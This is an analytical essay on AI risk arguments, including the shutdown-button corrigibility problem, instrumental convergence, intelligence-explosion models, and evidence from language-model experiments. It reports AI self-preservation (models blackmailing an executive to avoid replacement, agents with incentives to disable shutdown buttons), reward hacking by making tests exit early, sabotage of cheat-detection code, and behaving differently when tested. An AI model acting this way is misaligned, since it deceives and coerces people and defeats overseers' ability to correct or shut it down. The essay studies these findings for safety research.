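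Wiener attributes the fixed goal to slow human reactions, while Omohundro attributes it to the machine's own rationality. Better feedback would therefore help the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, but it would do little to correct a machine that works to keep its goal.

### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom (2012) gave the argument its best-known form in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", so almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A highly intelligent machine in this sense could be one whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

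Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any goal. Some philosophers believe that anyone who fully understands morality will want to act on it. Bostrom replied that the thesis could still be true even if they are right, because a machine might plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty moral understanding requires. He allowed some exceptions, such as a very simple system that may be unable to hold a complicated goal, or a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and so might not stay intelligent for long.

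His instrumental convergence thesis is that there are several instrumental values, meaning things worth having as means, which would raise the chances of an agent's achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He discussed five:

- self-preservation
- keeping one's final goals unchanged
- becoming more intelligent
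- better technology
- more resources

Even a modest goal may not limit how many resources a machine pursues. Bostrom imagined a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can always count them again to slightly raise the probability it assigns to having succeeded, and more resources would allow more checks. It will keep checking unless some other action has a higher expected utility.

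Later summaries often omit the conditions he attached to the thesis. Expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that has equally powerful competitors or no easy way to gather resources. Software that can copy itself may also have little reason to preserve any one copy, provided that something continues to pursue its goal.

Neither thesis predicts a catastrophe. The orthogonality thesis allows for a benevolent superintelligence as well as a murderous one, and Bostrom noted that it does not mean that any particular goal would be easy to install. The convergence thesis applies only to agents that have goals and act on them. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, a forum essay, therefore argues that whether to expect superintelligent agents to seek power depends on which goals they are likely to have and how rational they are.

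### The shutdown button

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues asked whether one could build a maximiser that lets people correct it. They reduced the problem to a simple case in which the agent acts once, the programmers either press a button or don't, and the agent then acts again. A good design would make the agent shut down when they press the button, without giving it any reason to prevent or cause the press.

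Suppose that finishing the task is worth 10 to the agent, that the programmers press the button half the time, and that shutting down is worth some amount s. If the agent does not interfere, its expected utility is

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × s

Suppose also that the machine could disable the button, with no loss of utility from the act itself, or behave so alarmingly that the programmers would certainly press it. The table gives the machine's expected utility in each case.

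| Value of shutdown (s) | No interference | Button disabled | Press made certain | What the agent prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | To disable the button |
| 20 | 15 | 10 | 20 | To make the programmers press it |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | Nothing in particular |

When shutdown is worth nothing, the agent gains 5 by disabling the button. It does so because 10 is more than 5, not because it fears death. If disabling the button used up resources and reduced the task's value to 9, the agent would still do it whenever shutdown was worth less than 8. If shutdown was worth between 8 and 10, it would leave the button alone. This safe range narrows as disabling the button takes away less of the task's value.

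When shutdown is worth 20, the agent does best if the programmers press the button. If it cannot press the button itself, it may deliberately do something harmful to make them press it. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) nevertheless recommends building AI systems whose final goal is to shut down. Such a system would press its own button if it had access to it, whereas a paperclip maximiser might gather resources and resist shutdown. If the system found a way to escape human control, it would switch itself off, which would alert people to the problem. These benefits depend on the system being able to reach the button more easily than it could frighten people into pressing it.

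Valuing shutdown at exactly 10 removes both incentives only while the task is worth 10. If luck raises the task's value to 30, the agent again has a reason to protect itself. If the task goes badly and its value falls to 4, shutdown becomes the better outcome. Soares and colleagues therefore examined a correction based on work by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford. The correction keeps adjusting the value of shutdown to match what the agent would expect to get if nobody pressed the button.

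The corrected agent shuts down on command, and it will not give up any reward to change the chance that the shutdown button is pressed. But it has a strange incentive to gamble. Suppose it will receive 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected reward is 5. It could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent's expected reward without a press is 10, and the correction raises the value of shutdown to 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, as if pressing the button after the coin lands tails could change how it landed.

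Soares and colleagues found a second fault that seemed harder to repair. An agent that obeys its own shutdown button may build other machines that do not obey the shutdown command. An agent writing software for heavy machinery on a building site, for example, would not accept even the slightest inconvenience to make the machinery obey the command, because the correction compensates the agent in advance for any loss after the button is pressed.

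They also rejected the obvious remedy of penalising deception, because an agent with a reason to mislead its programmers would look for ways of influencing them that the definition of deception did not cover. They compared the penalty to repairing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil.

*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility*, a forum post, presents these results as straightforward consequences of maximising expected utility, which do not depend on any special feature of buttons. The results are therefore hard to dispute for a maximiser, but they give little guidance about any other kind of system. Soares and colleagues suggested that a solution might require abandoning utility maximisation, though they did not know what could replace it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has since described the shutdown problem as more of an engineering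 problem than a philosophical one. That seems right, since the practical question is whether engineers have to build maximisers at all.

### Possible goals and likely goals

Ben Garfinkel uses a comparison with aeroplane windows to argue against inferring actual designs from the range of possible ones. Aeroplanes fly with their windows closed because engineers design them that way. Similarly, we can learn little about the goals developers will give a machine by counting the dangerous goals it could have.

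The objection does not settle how well developers can choose. Burden et al. report two of Garfinkel's reasons for hope. First, if progress is gradual, moderately capable systems will misbehave first, and developers can correct later designs. Second, understanding what an operator wants helps make a system useful, so developers are less likely to build a highly capable machine that they have no idea how to align.

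There are replies to both. Burden et al. point out that the ability to deceive might improve suddenly even if other abilities improve slowly. The early warnings would then stop when people most needed them. They add that alignment research has proved harder than making systems more capable. Training also selects a system by its behaviour, and a system whose goal is to help may behave just like one that only pretends to have that goal. Nobody can yet read a machine's goals as confidently as they can observe its behaviour.

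Bostrom wrote in 2012 that a machine devoted to the decimals of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare. Language models make this doubtful, because their training text is full of human concerns and it isn't obvious how a developer would make one pursue nothing except pi. It may still be difficult to make one reliably pursue the right goals.

### Whether rationality requires a goal

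Omohundro's argument that machines will turn themselves into maximisers relies on what AI safety researchers call coherence theorems. These are supposed to prove that any agent that does not maximise expected utility will sometimes choose a strategy that is worse for it in some respect and better in none. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that no such theorem exists, mainly by examining what the usually cited theorems state.

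Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for instance, shows that an agent's behaviour fits the maximisation of expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms. It doesn't show that breaking an axiom leaves the agent worse off. The disputed axiom is completeness, which requires the agent to prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them. If the agent is indifferent, even the smallest improvement to one option will make it prefer that option. The essay's counterexample is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album. Someone who cannot choose between them may still be unable to choose after a dollar is added to the egg. Such a person has incomplete preferences, which no utility function can represent.

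A trader can try to exploit this. The owner of the egg and the dollar swaps them for the album, having no preference either way, and then swaps the album for the egg alone. Each trade was acceptable, but the owner is now a dollar poorer. The owner can prevent this loss with a simple rule of never accepting anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Having given up the egg and the dollar, they will then refuse the egg alone, and keeping the album goes against none of their preferences. *There are no coherence theorems* shows that, under some assumptions, the rule always works. It traces the mistake to a 2007 paper in which Omohundro overlooked completeness.

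Defenders of the older view have a more modest argument. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* holds that if a machine's inconsistencies are too subtle for people to find, people may as well reason about it as though its preferences were consistent. This is sensible advice for playing against such a machine. But the argument addresses circular preferences, and the owner of the album has none. Bostrom had conceded a related point in 2012, that an agent unlikely to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by holding some incoherent beliefs and may save effort.

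Complete preferences would not show that a machine has a dangerous goal either. A machine might answer each question and then do nothing until the next one. If we assign a utility of 1 to every history in which it does exactly this and 0 to every other history, the machine maximises expected utility but has no incentive to acquire resources or survive. The danger comes from preferences about the future state of the world, which the theorem does not require.

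The better argument for expecting machines to have goals is that people want to buy machines that get things done. Burden et al. attribute this argument to the writer Gwern Branwen. A system that trades stocks for profit will earn more than one that only answers questions about shares. Skill at choosing actions also helps a system learn, for example by picking the most useful data to study.

### Pinker and Drexler on where wants come from

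The psychologist Steven Pinker thinks the fear of ambitious machines confuses intelligence with motivation. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (Pinker, 2019), he wrote that "being smart is not the same as wanting something." He argued that people want to dominate rivals because natural selection, a competitive process, shaped their brains, and that intelligence itself does not produce this desire.

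That sentence comes close to stating the orthogonality thesis, which people usually cite to support the opposing view. Pinker left out cases like Omohundro's chess robot, which has no evolved desire for power and resists being unplugged only because it could not play chess afterward. Critics can fairly say that stories in which a computer conquers the world out of pride project a human drive for dominance onto machines, but instrumental convergence does not require that motive.

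Pinker separately argued against the worry, which he traced to Wiener, that machines would take instructions too literally. For example, a machine told to keep the water behind a dam at a certain level might flood a town. For this to happen on a large scale, he argued, the machine would have to be brilliant enough to rearrange matter but too stupid to understand an ordinary request, and its designers would have to give it control of the world without testing it. He thought that interpreting what a speaker means is part of intelligence.

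The usual reply to Pinker is that a machine may understand its makers without sharing their aims. Soares and colleagues stressed that an agent could realise its programmers had meant to give it a different goal and still have reason to keep the one it has. This is correct for a machine whose goal was settled before it learned to understand people. Pinker's point is stronger for language models, which learn to interpret requests and to carry them out through much of the same training. They often fail, but seldom because they take an ordinary sentence too literally.

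Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, developed the evolutionary argument further in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025). He compares what evolution selects with what AI developers select. Evolution acts on whole organisms whose ancestors all survived long enough to reproduce, so self-preservation came before every other ability. Developers adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it performs well on tasks, and nothing in that process rewards the model for continuing to exist.

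Drexler thinks the default result is "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or a role. He notes that a program trained to win a game has not been trained to want to play often, or at all. This directly answers the chess robot example, which assumes a goal covering all the games the robot might ever play. He also argues that people misuse Bostrom's convergence thesis when they apply it to every intelligent system, because Bostrom stated it for agents that pursue final goals.

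Drexler still sees risks in AI. He compares models to dogs and farm animals, which people bred to be useful, and he fears systems that become too good at pleasing us. Social media algorithms have already caused addiction and polarisation while doing what their owners wanted. He also describes a "mimicry" channel, through which language models trained on text by and about people who cling to life and pursue power may reproduce such behaviour when the context calls for it. He considers these patterns easier to change than a drive on which the whole system depends.

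For large projects, Drexler proposes dividing the work as organisations do. Some systems would draft plans, and people would choose among the plans with help from other systems. Others would carry out tasks with limited authority and resources, and separate systems would check the results. Correction would be an ordinary part of the work because revising the plan is one of the steps.

Drexler's case is stronger on what training produces by default than on what companies will choose to build. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, notes that he says little about what happens when people would want agents. Such situations are now common, and some models already manage teams of subagents on long tasks. Drexler acknowledges in a note that reinforcement learning and economic pressure can produce goal-directed systems, but he regards these as risks of particular designs, which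 developers can avoid.

Part of the remaining dispute is about the word "want". Yudkowsky and Soares argued in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that one can reason about an AI as though it had wants even if it has none. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on a computer science blog, questions this step in particular, though it grants that a clever machine bent on destroying humanity could succeed. The book's wording is partly justified, because a system cannot finish a long task unless it keeps finding ways around obstacles, and that is much of what people mean by wanting a result. But a system need only want the result in this sense while it is working on the task.

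### Tests on language models

Pinker wrote in 2019 that no AI program had made a move towards enslaving its programmers. In June 2025 Anthropic published experiments on 16 models from several companies, in which models acted against the people in charge of them, though only in an invented setting. In the best-known scenario, a model manages email for a fictional company, with instructions to promote American industrial competitiveness. It reads that an executive plans to shut it down that afternoon and replace it with a system that has a different goal. It also reads messages revealing that the executive is having an affair.

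Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96 percent of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80 percent. Many of the models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail would protect their goal. This looks like the case in which shutdown is worth 0.

Another version of the experiment, in which the researchers told the models that the replacement would pursue the same goal, fits the theory less well. An agent devoted to that goal would lose little or nothing by accepting replacement, as Bostrom's remark about copies implies. Most of the models still blackmailed the executive at least some of the time. Drexler's idea of mimicry explains this better, since the story of a threatened employee who finds a compromising email is familiar. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5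 percent of those in which it stated that it was in a test. A model might behave this way because it was playing a part or because it was hiding its intentions from its testers.

The experiments show that models will harm people to avoid being replaced when a scenario pushes them towards it, which is alarming whatever the cause. They are weak evidence that models pursue a fixed goal, because the researchers supplied the goal in the instructions and that goal lasted for only one conversation. Anthropic had not seen such behaviour in real use at the time.

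In November 2025, Anthropic published a second set of experiments, on what models learn from cheating. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program exit early so that the tests appear to pass. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real programming tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, and at about the same point in training it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to help write code to detect this sort of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 percent of attempts.

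The researchers found that they could prevent most of the spread of misbehavior by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated just as much, but it was far less likely to misbehave elsewhere. The rewards were the same in both cases, so a goal of scoring as highly as possible by any means cannot explain the difference. Permission changed the meaning of cheating, and a model seems to learn to act like an untrustworthy character only when it cheats against its instructions.

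This result undermines the picture of a machine that maximises a goal its designers wrote down. It is still worrying, because a mistake in one kind of training task can alter a model's conduct in unrelated ones. The change also partly persisted after ordinary safety training on chat conversations. The model then behaved well in chats but continued to misbehave in tasks where it acted as an agent.

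*The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) asks more directly whether models fail like agents with the wrong goal or like confused ones. It takes its name from a 2023 suggestion by the researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently, so that a single goal describes them less well. The study gives a model the same task many times and divides its error into two parts:

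error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that repeats in the same direction, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose three machines are meant to cut rods 100 centimetres long. The first always cuts them at 90. Its bias is 10, its squared error is 100 and its incoherence is zero, as if it were aiming at the wrong length. The second cuts at 90 or 110 at random. Its average is correct, so its squared error of 100 is all variance and its incoherence is 100 percent. The third cuts at 80 or 100 at random. Its average is 90, so its squared bias is 100. Its variance is also 100, which makes it 50 percent incoherent.

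The researchers applied this measure to reasoning models on multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or acted, the larger the share of its failures that came from variance, even after controlling for task difficulty. Larger models were more coherent on easy questions, but in several settings they were less coherent than smaller ones. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function, a nearly pure case of pursuing a goal. As these models grew, they learned the correct goal faster than they learned to pursue it consistently, so variance came to account for most of the remaining error.

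*The Hot Mess of AI* concludes that failures dominated by variance will look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong objective. This is the most direct evidence against the assumption of a fixed goal, because that assumption predicts that more capable machines will fail more consistently. But incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as both kinds of error shrink. If a model's total error falls from 100 to 10 while its incoherence rises from 50 to 80 percent, its systematic error falls from 50 to 2, which is also reassuring about the model's goals. Another model might become less erratic but keep a small, serious systematic fault, such as a tendency to disable monitoring.

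The measure also depends on knowing the right answer and on the model behaving as usual during the test. A system that behaved well only while its overseers were watching would show little bias. The blackmail experiments showed that models can sometimes tell when they are being tested, so the study cannot rule out a hidden goal. It does show that when today's models work for longer, they tend to become incoherent more than they pursue a plan of their own.

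## Self-improvement and an intelligence explosion

The third framing assumption is that machines able to design better machines will set off explosive self-improvement. This assumption still dominates the debate. The economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) writes in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco centres on the kind of explosion Good and Vinge described. People can now begin to test the assumption, because AI companies use their models to build the next ones.

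### The premise Good left out

Good's paragraph of 1965 contains the following argument:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can, including better designers.
4. (Unstated) The returns to design effort do not fall too fast as the machines improve.
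5. So each machine will design a better one, at a growing pace, and there will be an intelligence explosion.

Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but this doesn't follow from the first three steps. Suppose that people build a machine that scores 100 on some measure of design skill, and that it builds one that scores 110. If every later machine also improves on its designer by 10, the scores rise without limit. But if each gain is half the size of the last, the scores run 110, 115, 117.5 and never reach 120. In that case, there is no intelligence explosion even though every machine designs a better one.

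### Three views of the returns

The philosopher David Chalmers stated the missing premise in *The Singularity* (2010). He argued that once people have built AI at the human level, a more intelligent machine will follow, and then a far more intelligent one, unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate ban intervenes. The last step depends on what he called the proportionality thesis. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) quotes a later wording, in which an increase of δ in a system's intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Of the two series of machines above, only the first follows this rule.

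The thesis doesn't specify how long each machine takes to design the next. If each took ten years, the first series would improve steadily, by one point a year, forever.

Yudkowsky asks how large the returns are, and illustrates the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. A reactor's behavior depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k stays below 1 and grows if k stays above 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006 and doubled its output every two minutes, which left ample time to shut it down. It grew this slowly because a small share of the neutrons come out after a delay. If k had been 1.0006 without the delayed neutrons, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

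Yudkowsky described three possibilities for machines that reinvest their intelligence in improving themselves. In the "fizzle", gains in performance require exponentially more work. For example, if 1,000 units of work return their base-10 logarithm, 3, then reinvesting those 3 units raises the return only to about 3.001. In the "combustion", each unit reinvested returns slightly more than one, as seems to happen in the world economy, and AI gradually speeds up growth. In the "explosion", each unit returns far more than one, and a machine quickly improves itself by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing computing power.

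Yudkowsky defended the third possibility, partly by citing human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it, so better brains did not become drastically harder to find. People have also never been able to use scientific advances to enlarge their own brains, as a machine could. The evolutionary evidence is thin, because the time natural selection took is a poor guide to how hard engineers will find the next step. Yudkowsky himself called this summary "incredibly oversimplified". The paper's more lasting contribution was his request that each side state a curve of returns that historical data could prove wrong.

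The philosopher David Thorstad argued in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the historical data count against an intelligence explosion. Good ideas become harder to find. Economists have estimated that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. A process with many parts also tends to move only as fast as its slowest part, and physical limits eventually stop any growth. Thorstad added that exponential growth in hardware has often brought only linear gains in what computers can do. In his view, Chalmers and Bostrom had not given strong enough evidence for such an unusual claim.

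These objections refute Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but they leave one possible. Chip density kept doubling for decades despite the falling returns because the number of researchers grew fast enough to make up for them. If AI systems do the research, every improvement also adds researchers. An explosion would then depend on their number growing faster than the difficulty of the work.

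### A simple model

Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of chips. Say that software quality doubles when the same chips can do twice as much work, so each doubling also doubles the number of AI researchers the chips can run. Let r be the number of times quality doubles for each doubling of the total research effort to date.

To double quality, cumulative effort must then grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before, but twice as many researchers are there to supply it. It takes

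2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. Good's unstated premise corresponds to r being greater than 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Each doubling takes, compared with the last | First five doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 6, 8.1, 10.9, 14.6, 19.7 | About 27 years |
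| 1 | As long | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 | About 20 months |

Small differences in r have large effects, and published estimates lie on both sides of 1. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought put r at about 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 0.4, each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last, so progress soon becomes very slow. At 3.6, each doubling takes 0.6 times as long as the last. The range is wide partly because the evidence comes from years in which people did the research. The number of researchers and the supply of chips grew together in those years, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

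When r is 2, the model also gives an impossible result, because the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 20.5 months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of such models, doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. Real growth would eventually fall below the model's curve, just as exponential population growth slows when food runs short.

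The study also identifies where the break is likely to occur. Growth can approach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time, the time for one pass through the feedback loop, shrinks towards zero. In the last row of the table, the tenth doubling takes eight days. If companies still needed two months to train a new model, the improvements could not feed back into research that fast. This delay would restrain the explosion, as delay did in Fermi's reactor. Even so, growth can outpace every exponential without approaching infinity in a finite time, and a thousandfold gain in two or three years would still be alarming.

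The model also ignores the fact that researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts. Doubling their number less than doubles their output, so the model is too optimistic about growth in this respect. But it also leaves out a possible source of growth, because it counts only how many AI researchers the chips can run, not how intelligent each one is. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore calls the result an "efficiency explosion" and treats it as a lower bound, since the AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

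### Explosion, fast takeoff and discontinuity

An intelligence explosion is a feedback process, a fast takeoff is a quick transition from human-level AI to superintelligence, and a discontinuity is a jump far above the earlier trend. Any of them can occur without the others, though people often use the terms interchangeably.

With r at 2 and a first doubling of six months, the model produces an explosion and a fast takeoff but no discontinuity, because progress follows a smooth curve that an observer could have extrapolated. If the first doubling took 20 years, the same explosion would last 68 years. A lucky discovery that brought ten years' worth of progress in a day would be a discontinuity even if people made it without help from machines. A new technique can also speed up progress without feedback, as reasoning models did.

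The distinction matters for the argument in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In a 2019 essay written at the Future of Humanity Institute, Tom Adamczewski pointed out that three of the book's main claims rest on a discontinuity:

- One AI system could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the rest of the world. If progress is gradual, its rivals will be nearly as capable.
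- A treacherous turn is likely. If progress is gradual, weaker systems will try to deceive people first and fail, which will warn everyone.
- People will get no second try at alignment. If progress is gradual, they can learn from mistakes made with systems too weak to do irreparable harm.

Adamczewski found that Christiano and the researcher Katja Grace no longer assumed a sudden jump in AI capabilities but still saw misalignment as the source of the danger. They feared that people would hand over more and more of the economy to misaligned systems, until human values no longer determined the future. Others had shifted their concern to misuse and war. Adamczewski noted that these newer arguments were much less detailed than Bostrom's.

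Readers of a forum summary of the essay disagreed about how much a gradual path would help. One doubted that developers would repair misaligned systems early, because a flawed system can be "aligned enough" to be useful while it is weak, and the flaw may be hard to remove even when everyone can see it. Another imagined decades of worsening accidents, with bitter political arguments over each, ending in one that nobody could undo. A third thought that many people who prepared for a discontinuity considered it unlikely but too dangerous to ignore. That is a reasonable motive for the work, though researchers seldom make clear in their agendas which problems they include as a precaution against an unlikely event.

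Adamczewski's point also needs qualifying, because a steep enough curve can have the same effect as a jump. In the model with r at 2, a company three months ahead of its rival begins with software about 1.4 times as good as its rival's. Fifteen months later, the same three-month lead makes its software almost five times as good, although both companies have stayed on the trend. The rival has less and less time to respond, and so does anyone trying to learn from the last system's mistakes.

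### Christiano's case for gradual progress

In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), Christiano gave the best-known argument against a discontinuity in AI progress. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that is very good at improving AI, somebody will build one that is mediocre at it. Many companies will be looking for any advantage, so they will use the mediocre system at once, and progress will already be fast when the better one arrives.

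The main evidence on the other side was the gap between humans and chimpanzees. Human brains are only about three times as large, yet only humans build cities. Christiano answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, and that progress was quick once selection favoured the relevant skills. Companies, in contrast, will be trying to make AI useful at every stage, so they are unlikely to miss such a large gain.

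Christiano forecast a "slow" takeoff, in which world economic output would double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. At recent rates, a doubling takes more than 20 years, so even this takeoff would be the fastest economic growth in history. He also stressed that a slower takeoff means AI has a larger effect early on, since weaker systems would already be changing the economy.

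Events have so far supported the first part of this argument, because companies put AI systems that were mediocre researchers to work as soon as they had them. The economic forecast may still fail. World output has not yet doubled in four years, and Christiano now expects AI to progress much faster than that would suggest. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Christiano predicted very rapid progress in a November interview, thought that AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause. A person can therefore reject the idea of a discontinuity and still expect very little time to prepare.

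### OpenAI and the history of GPT-2

Whether AI progress is sudden or gradual affects when a company should release its models. In its 2025 statement *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says it used to picture AGI as a "discontinuous moment" when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now regards the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

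In a discontinuous world, according to the statement, a company can only practise for the AGI moment, which it does by treating current systems with more caution than their abilities seem to warrant. OpenAI's example was its language model GPT-2, whose full version it initially withheld in 2019 because it feared malicious uses. In a continuous world, a company makes the next system safe by learning from the present one. OpenAI therefore favours "iterative deployment", releasing a series of models and studying how people use each one, and concludes that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

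Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, accused the company of rewriting this history. He said that OpenAI had already practiced iterative deployment with GPT-2 by releasing it in stages and sharing what it learned at each one (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He asked what part of this had depended on thinking of AGI as discontinuous, and answered, "None of it." He feared that the new account would make caution look alarmist and lead the company to keep releasing models unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

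The known facts favour Brundage on GPT-2. The danger OpenAI named in 2019 was misuse by people, which does not require a sudden leap to AGI. A staged release also makes little sense if nobody can learn anything from weak systems. Some people at OpenAI may well have expected a discontinuity, but the company would probably have handled GPT-2 the same way if they had not. By the difference test, OpenAI has overstated the influence of that assumption. Attributing earlier caution to a mistaken theory also suits a company that wants to release models quickly.

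MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, which speaks only for its author, criticises the inference that progress will be safe because it is continuous. In forecasting, progress is continuous if new observations fit the trend of past data, however steep the trend. OpenAI's statement predicts that the world after AGI will probably differ from today's more than today's differs from the 1500s, and that the transformation will begin within a few years. Predicting such a change does not make it manageable. The reply also objects that OpenAI expects critics to prove the danger, when a company building something that might cause human extinction should have to prove that it is safe. Brundage had also complained about the burden of proof, although he thinks far more highly of iterative deployment.

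MIRI's objection is sound, and it identifies a condition that OpenAI left out. Lessons from one model help with the next only if the two are similar enough and there is time to apply the lessons. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative similarly told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are minor. An intelligence explosion would not meet this condition even if progress were perfectly smooth. It would also happen mainly inside companies, using models that the public had not yet seen.

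### How much of the research AI does

In September 2026, Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki and others warned governments that an intelligence explosion might be near. Their paper, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, came from a Cambridge University programme and appears on the website of GovAI, a research institute. According to Anthropic figures in the paper's summary, AI systems were completing 26 percent of the company's AI research and development with only high-level supervision by August, up from 1 percent five months earlier. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, also cites the paper as reporting that AI's share of the code Anthropic approved rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. Some of the paper's tentative extrapolations suggest that AI systems could be carrying out months-long research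 projects by mid-2028.

Only a few thousand people work on the most advanced AI. The paper's main argument is that companies can copy an AI that does research and run the copies in parallel, which could add the equivalent of millions of people. The copies would help build better successors, which would enlarge the effective workforce again. Chan and colleagues think this loop could overcome both diminishing returns and the difficulty of automating some tasks, though they call the evidence preliminary.

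The figure of 26 percent does not show how much faster the research goes. If it measures the share of working time that AI has taken over, and AI does that work instantly, the other 74 percent still takes as long as before. The research as a whole then goes only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Any greater gain must come from AI helping people with the remaining work. This is Thorstad's point about bottlenecks, and it applies until AI can do nearly everything.

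Employees' own estimates are higher. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, in which the median respondent claimed to produce about four times as much with AI as without it. Its engineers were writing eight times as many lines of code a day, though Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In a 2025 experiment, METR had also found that experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. AI tools have improved greatly since then, but people may still be poor judges of how much time they save.

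METR then measured the pace of progress more directly. Between August and October 2026, a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) bases its public findings on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic has made as much progress in one year as it would have made in about two at the earlier pace.

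METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, though it thinks other factors helped start it in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. AI systems could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on their own.

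The factor of 1.9 is a rough estimate. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including all developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. The calculation also relies on the distances between models on a capability index, which are less reliable than the index's ranking of them. The benchmarks mostly test well-specified tasks and have few questions left that Anthropic's models cannot answer.

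Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors, so readers must trust METR's judgement. METR has some claim to that trust because it took no payment from Anthropic and disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's staff had not expected substantial acceleration, so they were not simply confirming what they already believed. He adds that the acceleration is much clearer when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. Someone who saw only the public models could attribute it to a single jump.

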